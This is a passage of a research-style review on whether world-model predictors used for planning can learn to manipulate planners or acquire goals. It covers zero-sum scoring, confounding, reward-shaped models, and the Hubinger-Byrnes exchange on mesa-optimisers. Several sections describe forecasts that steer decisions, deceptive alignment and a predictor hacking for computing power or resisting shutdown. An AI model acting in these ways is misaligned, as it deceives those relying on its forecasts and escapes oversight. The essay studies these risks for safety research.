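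Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the part of the error that the predictor is responsible for. The decision-maker repeats the action n times under the same forecast f, records the frequency p̂ of good outcomes, and uses

(f − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

This takes at least two trials to compute, and on average it equals (f − p)², so an unpredictable outcome no longer counts against the predictor. In the two-action example, both rows of the table would now have an expected error of zero, so the predictor would neither gain nor lose by misreporting action 1.

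Hudson's remedy subtracts another predictor's score instead. With two predictors, the first receives

S₁ = s(p₁, o) − s(p₂, o)

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, o is the outcome, and p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the action taken. The second predictor receives the same amount with the opposite sign, which makes the contest zero-sum. For each action, the planner believes whichever forecast is more favourable.

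Suppose both predictors report 0.2 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. The planner takes action 2 and both predictors receive zero. If one of them changes its report for action 1 to the true 0.5, the planner takes action 1, and that predictor beats the other by an expected 0.22. A predictor can also gain by correcting an exaggeration they share. If both report 0.6 for action 2 and one switches to the true 0.25, the planner still takes action 2 because of the other's report, and the one that switched wins by an expected 0.25.

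Hudson's proof generalises these two cases. In an equilibrium, where no predictor can do better by changing only its own reports, every predictor has an expected score of zero. Reports that overrate some action or underrate the best one are not an equilibrium, because at least one predictor could expect to score above zero by correcting its report. The planner therefore takes its preferred action and has a true forecast for it. Steering the planner towards a predictable action doesn't help a predictor, because it raises both scores by the same amount.

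A further theorem shows that, among symmetric rules, only those with this zero-sum form can do this for a decision-maker whose preferences may be any consistent ranking of the possible results. The rule may also include a term that depends only on the other predictors' reports. Hudson infers that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

Zero-sum scoring needs at least two predictors, and it only weakly favours honesty about actions that the planner doesn't take. The planner can create a strict incentive for honesty about more actions by choosing at random among those it finds acceptable, without risking a disastrous one. Having many actions to compare is a smaller problem, since Hudson's search method repeatedly halves the set of candidates and would need about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

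The assumption that all predictors know the same facts is harder to satisfy. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers, A or B, is more likely to finish on time. Suppose one predictor knows that the chances are 70% for A and 80% for B, while the other reports 50% and 80%. If the informed predictor is honest, the manager hires B and both predictors receive zero. If it reports 81% for A, the manager hires A. The informed predictor's forecast is 11 points too high and its rival's is 20 points too low, so it expects to outscore its rival by 0.028 under a squared-error rule. Hudson leaves unequal information to future theoretical work.

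### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences usually took the action with the best forecast. Hudson then trained networks to predict the outcomes and let the gradient run through the decision-maker's choice, so that training rewarded a network for influencing that choice.

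One network was trained on its own log score, and a second was trained on the difference between its score and that of a fixed copy with identical forecasts. A third used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts and score them against each other. This created a mild version of unequal information between the two forecasts.

The network without zero-sum scoring became the most accurate of the three about the actions the decision-maker took. Its average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. From that point, the decision-maker's utility stopped improving, while utility and both measures of accuracy kept rising under both zero-sum versions. Hudson explains that the manipulation reinforces itself. The worse the forecast for an action, the more the network gains from keeping the decision-maker away from it,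 and the less it gains from a correction that would make the action look attractive.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to manipulate the choice, and compared the two zero-sum versions with removing the gradient through the decision-maker's choice. The dropout version reduced the manipulation fastest and furthest, and gave the decision-maker the highest utility. The version with an identical copy did about as well as removing the gradient, as one would expect, because the two produce nearly the same updates. The results didn't change much when Hudson used squared error, more than two predictors, or networks first trained on historical data.

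A predictor can learn to manipulate decisions when its training rewards manipulation, and different training can largely undo this. Hudson added the reward by hand, so the simulation doesn't show that ordinary training would include it.

### Does ordinary training reward manipulation?

Let π(a) be the probability that the planner takes action a, and S_a the expected score of the forecast for that action. The average score is J = Σ_a π(a) S_a. Its slope with respect to the network's weights has two parts:

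∇J = Σ_a π(a) ∇S_a + Σ_a S_a ∇π(a)

The sum containing ∇S_a, the accuracy term, improves the forecasts for the actions that the planner takes. The sum containing ∇π(a), the steering term, moves the planner towards actions with high scores. In the two-action example, the accuracy term is zero when the reports are honest, but the steering term still pushes the forecast for action 1 down because that action has the lower score.

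Ordinary training of an action-conditioned predictor treats the recorded actions as fixed, so it computes only the accuracy term. This is still true if a robot chooses actions with its current predictor and then trains the predictor on the new recordings. Boeken and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, such training produces correct forecasts for the observed actions, and that retraining doesn't change those forecasts.

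Something else would have to cause a predictor trained this way to manipulate the planner, and Hudson suggests several possibilities. The network might contain an internal search that picks forecasts by their expected score. It might learn from historical data and then generalise badly to situations where it can influence the outcome. Or the developers might use a training method other than gradient descent, or select among finished networks, which Krueger and colleagues found can reward steering in very small learners. For example, if a company tried both predictors in the table and kept the one with the better average score, it would keep the one that misreports action 1.

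Even then, the predictor gains only if some actions have more predictable results than others. It gains nothing with the cart that follows the exact rule s′ = s + a, because every move is perfectly predictable. The predictor also can't exploit the planner's preferences unless they stay the same throughout training or appear in its inputs. V-JEPA 2-AC never receives the goal photograph, so it could have a fixed bias towards certain actions but couldn't adjust its errors to each new goal.

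A forecast can also influence the outcome it predicts if the actions are described too broadly. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast about each restaurant but not about each dish. If the forecast is that the diner won't enjoy a certain restaurant, they may order something cheap there and so make the forecast come true. A robot has the same problem if its planner gets a forecast for "pick up the cup" and a lower-level controller then uses that forecast to choose a grip.

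### Errors on actions that nobody tries

A predictor can give the false reports in the table without any incentive to. Suppose action 1 happens to fail in four of its first five trials, as it would about 16% of the time. The predictor then forecasts 0.2 for it, so the planner switches to action 2, whose forecast settles at 0.25. The planner never tries action 1 again, so the forecast for action 1 stays at 0.2.

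Boeken and colleagues call such forecasts observationally correct, because they are right for every action that can occur, but not counterfactually correct. The records show good accuracy for the chosen action and poor accuracy for the other, as they would under manipulation. An engineer can tell manipulation from a leftover mistake by changing the planner's goal. If the goal is now the bad outcome, reports of 0.2 and 0.25 lead the planner to take action 1, where the false forecast has an expected score of −0.92. A predictor that was steering the planner towards the easier action, and had information about the new goal, would raise its report for action 1 above 0.25 so that the planner kept taking action 2. A leftover mistake would stay at 0.2 until new trials corrected it.

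The predictor's leftover mistakes can do as much damage as manipulation, but they need a different remedy. The planner has to try the neglected action, or the engineers have to find recordings of it. Zero-sum scoring alone wouldn't be enough if both predictors had learned from the same five trials.

### Plans that exploit errors

A predictor can also seem to deceive a planner when the cause is the planner's own search, which favours plans that the predictor's errors make look better than they are. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compares the resulting plan to an adversarial example, an image altered until a classifier confidently mislabels it.

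The researchers measured the effect in three published world models that, like V-JEPA 2-AC, predict abstract representations of images. In one task, an agent had to get through a door into another room. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 candidate sequences per round, and the researchers executed its best plan after every round to see whether it worked. The success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner had lost 52% of the problems it had solved at some point. Across 13 combinations of model, task and search method, seven planners lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved.

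Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the door task to an error in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates, and the search chose oversized actions that looked good only because of the discrepancy. After the team retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plans succeeded 82% of the time. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped less, and it didn't reduce failures on a task with a robot arm and a cube. In that task, the planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

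The predictor's weights were frozen throughout, and the same input always gave the same forecast. A longer search changed only which forecasts the planner acted on. The pattern of errors also differed from that of manipulation. In Hudson's simulation, the manipulative network was unusually accurate about the actions that the decision-maker took. In the failures that Tian and colleagues found, the forecasts for the chosen plans were far too favourable, so the predictor would have scored badly on those plans.

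The predicted cost was almost useless for spotting bad plans, because the search had already made it low for both good and bad plans. Tian and colleagues instead trained a small network to infer, from successive predicted states, the total action that would lead from one to the next. The planner added a penalty when this didn't match the planned action. Success in the door task rose from 39% to 76% without any change to the world model. The check didn't significantly help planners that rarely lost a solved problem, and on one task success fell from 67% to 52%.

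Another repair limits what the search can adjust. The method in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) optimises a plan's intermediate states as well as its actions, so it could find slightly altered states that happen to produce a convenient prediction. To prevent this, it blocks the gradient through the states and keeps only the gradient through the actions.

Engineers can also train the predictor on trajectories that the planner produces. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) points out that world models usually learn from expert demonstrations, whereas a planner chooses whatever actions lower its objective, even ones no expert would take. The paper's method repeatedly corrects the planner's trajectories and trains the model on them. The planner therefore affects what the predictor learns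 from, but each update still moves a forecast towards the corrected result.

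## Can goals enter the predictor through its data or through reward?

An action-conditioned predictor learns from recordings that include actions chosen by someone with goals and knowledge. It may therefore pick up traces of those goals even if its loss measures only prediction error. Reward is a more direct route, because in some designs it can change the predictor's weights.

### What an action reveals about the person who took it

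Suppose 20% of the stretches on a certain road are icy. The driver always brakes on ice and brakes 25% of the time elsewhere. Braking leads to a skid with a probability of 0.5 on ice and 0.05 off it. The driver brakes on 40% of all stretches, and half of those are icy, so

P(skid | brake) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 27.5%

Now suppose a planner applies the brakes without regard to the road. Its choice says nothing about ice, which is still present 20% of the time:

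P(skid | do(brake)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%

A predictor that learns from recordings of this driver, and has no ice sensor, will output 27.5%. That is correct for a passenger who feels the driver brake, but for a planner deciding whether to brake, it is almost twice the true risk. Statisticians call this confounding, because the ice influences both the action and the outcome. The training loss doesn't reveal the problem, since 27.5% matches the recordings. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes the same mismatch in models like LeCun's, where the planner needs predictions of what would happen under a different action, but the model has learned what happened next in the logs.

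*WhatIf* (2026) proves that the two probabilities agree if the predictor's input includes everything that influenced the choice of action. Missing information therefore causes confounding only if it influenced that choice. If the driver couldn't see the ice either, and braked equally often everywhere, both probabilities would be 14%. The proof also requires each action to occur at least sometimes in each situation. This driver always brakes on ice, so even a predictor with an ice sensor couldn't learn from these recordings what would happen without braking.

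### Delusions in sequence models

Confounding gets worse when a model generates actions itself and then treats them as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. If the model then picks a box at random, the correct probability of finding the prize is one half, but the model predicts a prize with certainty because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the expert knew.

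They then tried a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Let θ be the best arm, a the model's own pull and o the result. There are two ways to update the probability of θ:

- Treating the pull as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
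- Treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Suppose the model starts with a 20% probability that each arm is the best, then pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Under the first rule, the probability for arm 3 rises to 33%, because the model counts its own pull as an expert's recommendation. Under the second, it falls to 8%. In the example runs of 20 pulls, two of the three models using the first rule settled on a wrong arm, while all three using the second ended up mostly pulling the best one.

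Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can delude themselves in the same way. A model that has generated the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" may then treat it as if it were written by someone who had read the menu. If people add the model's output to the next training set, retraining reinforces the mistake.

A remedy is to let the model act during training and have an expert show what they would have done at each step. Recordings alone can't provide this, because they don't show what would have followed if the model's action differs from the recorded one. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from an expert who knew something different. More recordings of the same kind don't solve this problem, although the problem matters less when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

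An action-conditioned predictor can make this mistake about a planner's proposals. Drivers pull out at a junction only when there is a gap in the traffic. If the predictor's input doesn't show the traffic, it may forecast a safe crossing for any plan that involves pulling out. In a long rollout, the predictor may treat each further bold move as more evidence that the road was clear.

Such forecasts are favourable, but they don't serve a goal. The model in the box example predicts a prize for either box, even if its planner would prefer the frog. A predictor whose goal was to get the prize would need to tell the boxes apart.

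### Assuming that an expert is in control

A predictor may also fill in actions that the planner leaves open. Suppose its recordings show a driver who always steers the cart towards position 2. The planner specifies only a first move of −1 from position 0 and requests the cart's position after two steps. The recorded driver would correct this move with +1, so the predictor outputs 0. But if the planner chooses −1 again, the cart ends up at −2.

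Specifying every action helps only if the predictor uses that input. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, show how it can learn to do without it. If π(a | s) is the expert's policy and T(s′ | s, a) gives the true probabilities of the next state, the recordings on average contain

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a T(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s)

Where the expert nearly always takes the same action, a predictor that ignores its action input and outputs T^π has almost the same loss as a correct one. Such a predictor predicts the expert's behaviour instead of the effect of the planner's action.

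The researchers tested predictors on tasks with the same physics as in training but a different goal. In one training task, the expert moved towards a block and pushed it into place, while in the new task the agent had to avoid the block. Models trained on pushing performed poorly on the new task, even though moving around was familiar from training. The researchers also replaced the recorded actions with others and measured how much the models' internal predictions changed. In all four environments, the change was smaller where the expert's goal left little variety in the recorded actions.

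Some of the failures came from the networks that process images. With simpler predictors that received the exact positions of the objects, planning in open space worked about as well for the new goals as for the old ones. But in tasks that involved touching objects, the prediction error often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand.

Recordings of experts contain mostly successes, so predictors trained on them may forecast success for actions that fail. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, includes a case in which a recorded attempt to lift a milk carton fails, but the model generates a clean lift.

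Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the effect in versions of Cosmos Policy, a robot model that outputs actions, future images and an estimate of how well the task will go. They altered successful action sequences and ran them in a simulator to see which failed. The model's values hardly depended on whether the actions would work. On one group of tasks, it gave 79% of the failing sequences a value above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for success, and its average values for successful and failing sequences differed by only 0.002. On another group, it rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated nearly every success as a failure.

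Further training on the altered sequences, labelled with their real outcomes, reduced the 79% to 30%, and to 38% on average over four separately trained models. New failures from the robot's own policy helped much less: in a matched comparison, training on them separated successes from failures by 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the altered sequences. An altered sequence starts from the same situation as a successful one, so the difference in outcome shows the effect of the changed action and gives the predictor something close to do(a).

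These errors don't show that a predictor has adopted the experts' goals. A predictor with the goal of making the robot succeed would rate failing actions low so that the planner avoided them. This predictor rates them highly, which makes failure more likely. The experts' goals enter the predictor only as an assumption about what usually happens next.

A predictor that fills in an expert's next move contains a model of the expert's policy. As long as the predictor uses this model only for forecasts, the model represents someone else's behaviour. If a program sends the predicted moves to the motors, the same computation becomes a policy, and the complete system pursues the expert's goals.

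### LawZero's answer

LawZero proposes to change the form of text data so that the predictor learns about goals without learning to imitate the people who have them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a network trained to continue human writing may acquire human drives such as self-preservation. Their procedure, epistemic contextualisation, treats direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results as facts. It treats everything else as a communication act, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. "I won't let anyone switch me off" would enter the dataset as a sentence that a character says in a particular novel, so the goal becomes what the paper calls "evidence to be explained".

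The predictor also has to learn whether claims are true. For each record of the form "A wrote X", a component called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that could explain it, and these must include "X is true". Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has leaked chemicals. The company would certainly deny a leak if there had been none, and would deny it 95% of the time if there had been one. After a denial, the probability of a leak is still about 9.5%. A model that imitates the company would output the denial, but LawZero's predictor should infer from the company's motives that the denial is weak evidence and output 9.5%.

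Contextualisation is a clear way to separate representing a goal from adopting it, but Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve without giving a finished algorithm. They also assume that the predictor will learn to judge what is true in fields where nearly all its data are claims, which they say needs testing.

Marking an action as someone's choice doesn't remove confounding either. If a record reads "a driver, who could see the road, braked", the predictor has a reason to consider ice as a hidden cause. But to get from 27.5% to 14%, the predictor has to find the right cause and estimate how often that cause is present. It can also still predict what a particular person would say next. If a scaffold repeatedly requested such predictions and acted on them, it would be imitating that person.

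### One network for states and actions

Some networks learn to predict both states and actions, so engineers can no longer point to one set of weights as the predictor and another as the policy. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *EgoAgent*, train a single transformer on video from head-mounted cameras, together with the wearer's body movements. The input alternates between images and body poses. After an image, a special marker makes the network predict the wearer's next movement. After the movement, another marker makes it predict an abstract representation of the next image. The total loss is

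L = 2 · L_rep + 1 · L_pred + 3 · L_act

where L_rep trains the image representation, L_pred measures the error in the predicted state and L_act the error in the predicted movement. All three terms change the shared weights. No term contains a reward, but the network learns what the paper calls the "human policy" as well as the dynamics of the world.

Robotics researchers use the term "world-action models" for systems that combine visual prediction with action generation. According to the tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), some generate a video of the desired future and then work out the actions that would produce it. Others model video and actions jointly, or use video prediction only as extra training for a policy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives GR-1 as an example in which predicting images shapes the network during training, but only the actions are needed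 when the robot runs. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026) presents a model that takes actions as input but doesn't generate them, and announces plans for a version that generates video and robot actions together.

A joint model represents the probability of an action and its result, which is the product of a policy and a predictor:

p(a, s′ | s) = p(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) assigns the first factor to the agent and the second to the universe, or to a world model that stands in for it. In a joint model, the user's query determines which factor the network supplies. The network supplies a likely action if the user leaves the action open, and predicts the result if the user fixes the action.

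Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that imagining the future first does not by itself turn imitation into planning. With ideal training, a model that samples a future from its demonstrations and then infers the matching action behaves just like one that imitates the action directly. Suppose that the driver on the icy road never skids without braking. Skids then occur on 11% of stretches, always after braking, and the driver brakes on 32.6% of the stretches without a skid. A model that first imagines one of these futures brakes with a probability of

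0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.326 = 40%

which is how often the driver braked. If the model can't see ice, it brakes 40% of the time on icy and dry stretches alike, so it copies the driver's average behaviour without the driver's reasons. The same network could support planning if an engineer fixed each possible action in turn and compared the results, but then confounding matters again. Yu constructs a set of environments in which no learner can always choose well from demonstrations alone, however many it sees, whereas one well-chosen trial of an action can settle the matter.

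Cosmos Policy provides some evidence that predicting and acting affect each other when one network does both. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on recordings of grasping, including failed attempts, to improve its predictions for a set of kitchen tasks. After 5,000 steps, its success at opening a drawer had fallen from 28 of 30 trials to 17, and its success at closing a pair of doors from 30 to 23. Part of the loss had trained it to reproduce the failed actions. When the researchers switched that part off for failed attempts, it opened the drawer in 20 trials and closed the doors in 30, but its predicted values separated good and altered actions less strongly. Fine-tuning a joint network to improve its predictions may therefore also change how it acts.

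A joint network can be an agent by some of the tests for policies, since the experts' goals may well be the best explanation of the actions it outputs. Its forecasts don't necessarily serve those goals, because training rewards accurate predictions of states and actions but has no term for forecasts that make the action succeed. Still, because the weights are shared, we can't simply assume that the part making the forecasts contains no policy.

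### How far reward shapes the predictor

Reward can affect a predictor's training to very different degrees, from not at all to defining the whole objective:

| Design | What the gradient favours | What the model may leave out | Built-in optimism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | Matching the next state | Unpredictable details, if it predicts an abstract state | No |
| Added reward head | Matching the next state and the reward | Details that compete with reward for limited capacity | No |
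| Value-equivalent model | Matching rewards and values | Anything that never affects reward | No |
| Joint return objective | High predicted return from realistic-looking transitions | Unlikely bad outcomes lose weight | Yes, if outcomes are uncertain |

V-JEPA 2-AC is in the first row. Its training recordings contained no rewards, so any bias towards success would have to come from the choice of recordings.

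A reward head is an extra output that predicts the reward. If r̂ is the prediction, r the actual reward and λ the weight that engineers give to it, the loss becomes

L = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖² + λ(r̂ − r)²

Calling reward prediction "training on reward" can be misleading, because the gradient doesn't push the predictor towards high rewards. If a robot drops a cup and receives no reward, a predictor that predicted zero reward has the lowest loss. But learning to predict reward does affect which features of the scene the network represents most precisely, especially if the network is too small to represent them all. The predictions can also be far too high for failing actions, as the value estimates in Cosmos Policy show.

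A value-equivalent model only has to get rewards and values right. Values are expected future rewards, usually with a discount γ on later ones. The model must satisfy

E_model[r + γ·v(s′)] = E_world[r + γ·v(s′)]

for every policy and every value function v in some chosen set. Suppose the cart's reward depends only on its position, and a vase at position 1 breaks if the cart passes. A model that tracks the position and ignores the vase gets every reward and value right. If the engineers later add a penalty for breaking the vase, the planner can't use it, because the model never predicts what happens to the vase. Such a predictor is less useful for LeCun's guardrails than one trained to reproduce everything the camera sees.

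A model that serves more goals has to keep more facts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that as the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true dynamics remain. Leaving the vase out of the model therefore reflects the designers' narrow choice of rewards. The omission makes the predictor depend on a goal without giving it a disposition to bring that goal about.

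MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known system of this type. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's loss, which has three terms for each predicted step. One compares the predicted reward with the real one. Another compares the predicted value with the rewards that followed plus an estimate from MuZero's search. The third trains the network to predict how often the search tried each move. No term compares a predicted board or screen with a real one.

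The reward and value terms in MuZero's training objective favour accurate predictions, including predictions that the player will lose. The move term brings in a goal more directly, because the search favours moves with high expected rewards and the network learns to output those moves without searching. The network therefore contains a reward-trained policy alongside its model of the game, and all the parts are trained together.

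He and colleagues also found that MuZero's model was much less general than the theory allows. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The predicted values were accurate over short horizons but got worse over longer ones, and the errors were largest for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take. When a search used the model without the policy's suggestions, it failed completely in two of the three environments. With the suggestions, the search stayed closer to familiar actions, for which the model was more accurate. So the predictor had become specialised to the agent that used it, though the experiments give no sign that it was steering that agent.

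### Training the model to expect high returns

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, go furthest, because they train the model and the policy on the same return-based objective. Usually the model minimises prediction error while the policy maximises reward, so a more accurate model doesn't always lead to a better policy. In the shared objective, the reward for each predicted transition is

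r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)) + constant

Here p gives the true probabilities and q the model's. The first term favours transitions with a high reward, and the second penalises transitions whose probability the model overestimates. Since p is unknown, a classifier trained to tell real transitions from predicted ones estimates the ratio.

The best model under this objective isn't the most accurate one. If τ is a possible course of events and R(τ) its total discounted reward, the optimal model gives it the probability

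q*(τ) ∝ p(τ) · R(τ)

Suppose the command +1 moves the cart 70% of the time, and the return is 3 if the cart moves and 1 if it doesn't. The optimal model predicts movement with a probability of 2.1 / (2.1 + 0.3) = 87.5%. If the designers swap the returns, the prediction falls to 44%, although the cart still moves 70% of the time. When the outcome is certain, the returns can't skew the prediction, so the optimal model is exactly right.

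This optimism appeared in experiments. In a small grid world, random disturbances pushed the agent in every direction equally often, but the learned model predicted that they would tend to push it towards the goal. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a puck, the model predicted that the puck would start moving towards the arm before the arm touched it. The arm's physics were deterministic, so an ideal model wouldn't have made this mistake, but a neural network of limited size left some uncertainty in the predictions, which training on reward could bias towards good outcomes. The optimism can still help during training, and in the grid world the policy learned faster than a standard method that had the correct dynamics.

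Eysenbach and colleagues compensate for the optimism by changing the reward in the same objective, which makes the objective a lower bound on the real return. But if someone reuses the model with the original reward, it overestimates the return. A guardrail that relied on the model could likewise underestimate a harm that the reward function penalised.

The cart's 87.5% has the same form as the forecast from the classifier that gives one class double weight, except that here the weight is the return. Both are preferences in LawZero's sense but not goal-directed dispositions, because they stay the same whatever effects they have. The return-weighted objective would also fail Bengio and colleagues' symmetry test, because it favours outcomes with higher returns.

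The model's training gradient comes from imagined events and from the classifier that distinguishes real transitions from predicted ones. It doesn't measure what a forecast causes in the world. Reward has made the model expect good outcomes, but it hasn't taught the model to choose forecasts that produce them.

### Could the cost change LeCun's world model?

LeCun's paper leaves open whether the gradient that passes from the cost through the world model to the action would also train the world model, and readers disagreed about this online. One argued that the configurator would have difficulty learning how to adjust the world model, the cost and the actor unless the modules adapted to one another during training. Another thought that the world model could learn by prediction alone, and that engineers could swap the modules as self-contained units.

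A gradient can pass through a model without changing it. Suppose the cart's predictor is s′ = s + θa, with the correct setting θ = 1. The cart is at 0, the proposed action is 1 and the target is 2, so the predicted cost is (θa − 2)². Its slope is −2 with respect to both the action and θ. An optimiser that adjusts the action to reduce this cost will increase it, which moves the real cart closer to the target, whereas one that adjusts θ will increase θ, which only makes the predictor say the cart will go further.

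A prediction loss would reduce the change in θ but might not eliminate it. If the engineers minimise (θ − 1)² + 0.1(θ − 2)², they get θ = 1.09, and the predictor overestimates every move by 9%. To travel two places, the planner then orders a move of 1.83, and the cart stops short. The planner's objective has changed the predictor's weights so that its predictions fall closer to the goal, which makes the goal harder to reach. Engineers can avoid this by blocking the gradient to θ but not to the action. V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't have the problem, because its weights stay frozen during planning and its search doesn't use gradients.

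The configurator could cause more trouble, since LeCun wants it to adjust the world model for each task and hasn't settled how to train it. If training rewards it for low predicted costs, it can choose settings that make the forecasts too optimistic. If training rewards it for low real costs, it may find settings that produce false but useful forecasts. Suppose a robot's unreliable planner often drives it too close to the edge of a table. A setting that exaggerates the danger of the edge would prevent falls, so the configurator would learn to use it. For a task in which the robot has to work at the edge, the configurator might learn to understate the danger.

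The forecasts would then change with the task even though the table was the same, and training would have kept those forecasts because of their effects on the planner. That is much closer to a goal-directed disposition than anything in MuZero or *Mismatched No More*, although the disposition would belong to the configurator and the world model together. It would also violate consequence-invariant training. Letting the configurator choose which details the world model predicts, but not what it predicts about them, would remove much of the opportunity for this.

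## Could goals arise that training never rewarded?

Gradient descent adjusts a predictor's weights to reduce its error, however the network computes its forecasts, so a network could learn to predict well by means that nobody intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes one such possibility, a mesa-optimiser, which is a search process inside a trained network that compares options by its own criterion. That criterion can differ from the training objective, as long as the network's outputs score well during training.

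A robot rewarded for reaching a charger that always stands under a lamp may learn to search for routes to the lamp, and so go to the wrong place when someone moves the charger. This is called proxy alignment. In deceptive alignment, the network has some unrelated goal, represents that it is in training, and performs well so that training does not change that goal.

A robot trained by reward might develop a planner. Planning ahead often earns more reward, so gradient descent will improve even a crude planner. A predictor that learns from recordings gains nothing by planning what to do, but it may still need to search.

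### Why a predictor might contain a search

A predictor might be trained on recordings of a cart that a planner is driving towards position 2, with the commands left out. To forecast where the cart will go, it could score the nine possible command sequences and pick the best, as the planner does. It could instead memorise the answers in a world this small, but not in a larger one. Similarly, a predictor of a strong chess player's next move has to work out which moves are good, because simulating the player's brain would take far too much computation.

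An action-conditioned predictor has less need to model planners, because it receives the planner's action as an input. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, has hardly any planners to predict. But a self-driving car's predictor has to forecast other drivers, and LawZero's predictor would have to answer questions about companies and governments.

Long forecasts may also require search. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes points out that people foresee a trip to the shops in large steps, such as driving there and then buying bread, rather than one fraction of a second at a time. If they find a "closed" sign, the whole expectation fails. A predictor that forecasts in such large steps has to choose which of many possible chains of events to examine.

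Byrnes also describes a network that considers several ways of processing its input, rates how well each is likely to work, and uses the one it rates highest. This is an inner optimiser, and he expects training to favour it. If its ratings are an imperfect guide to accuracy, the network will make bad forecasts in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes considers this a lack of capability rather than a danger, because the search only compares ways of making a forecast.

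The post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* is more pessimistic. A general predictor makes thousands of small decisions a second about which inputs to attend to and which computations to run first, and training has shaped these decisions to improve its accuracy. The post argues that if the predictor became able to get more computing power by hacking the machine it runs on, the natural generalisation would be to use that ability too. It doesn't claim that this must happen, only that it should be the default assumption.

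The search in the cart example uses the driver's criterion, and the search over ways of processing uses the expected quality of a guess. Neither search gives the predictor a goal about the outside world. That would require a search that compares the predictor's possible outputs by what they would cause.

### The exchange between Byrnes and Hubinger

Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of effect that a step in a computation can have. Some effects stay within the algorithm, and would be the same if the computer ran in a sealed bunker. Others pass through the outside world, as when a forecast persuades someone to buy a stock. Every computation has some outside effects, so Byrnes asks whether any step happens because of them. He calls the computation "within-universe processing" if none does, and "4th-wall-breaking processing", after the theatrical term for actors addressing the audience, if some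 do.

A robot trained by reward repeats movements that had good results. A predictor can avoid learning this way even if it has to predict its own internal activity. It can forecast that activity without changing its present computations to make the next forecast easier.

Byrnes argues that gradient descent on recorded data gives no push towards processing aimed at affecting the outside world, because the answers are already fixed. He uses "push" to mean that doing a little of something lowers the loss, and doing more lowers it further.

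Byrnes admits that the barrier isn't perfect. Some people who suspect that the universe is a simulation may try to influence whoever is running it, so processing aimed outside a system can appear without any obvious push. But people already choose actions for their consequences, so he thinks a predictor would have to make a bigger leap.

Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, objected in the comments that a deceptive model could have almost any goal. Byrnes agreed that a deceptive model with a goal in the outside world would score well if it somehow appeared, but he doubted that gradient descent would create one. He added that a model that did only within-universe processing would not steal computing power or resist being switched off, except by a freak accident.

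Hubinger replied that a model may try to cause things even if training never selected it for causing them. He expects deception mainly because a deceptive model may be a simpler solution than the alternatives, and training tends to produce simple solutions. Byrnes then said he was fairly confident that a model with only within-universe processing would be safe, but called his claim that training leads to such models a "low-confidence hunch".

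Hubinger and Byrnes also discussed what it means for a weight to have its value because of outside effects. Hubinger suggested that a weight might have its value just because it belongs to the simplest solution. Byrnes answered that this could be true of a weight that was also part of a scheme to exploit a flaw in the computer's memory, and that such a weight would have been different without the flaw. Hubinger accepted this, but pointed out that if simplicity can produce such weights, the absence of a reward for them doesn't rule them out.

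Byrnes therefore argued from simplicity. A robot that can't plan in the real world will fail at its task, so being simpler doesn't help it. But a predictor without real-world planning could predict recorded data just as well as one with it, and would be simpler. Byrnes also raised a possible objection, that planning might come automatically with abilities that prediction requires, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies. He thought he would disagree, but wasn't very certain. Hubinger said this objection was basically his.

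The disagreement is about how much a network must add to its predictive abilities before it can plan for itself. It may need to add very little, since ten lines of code turn the cart's predictor into an agent. A network that already searches in order to predict planners may need even less, but it still needs a goal, a connection that lets the search choose its forecasts, and a way to work out that it should be accurate during training.

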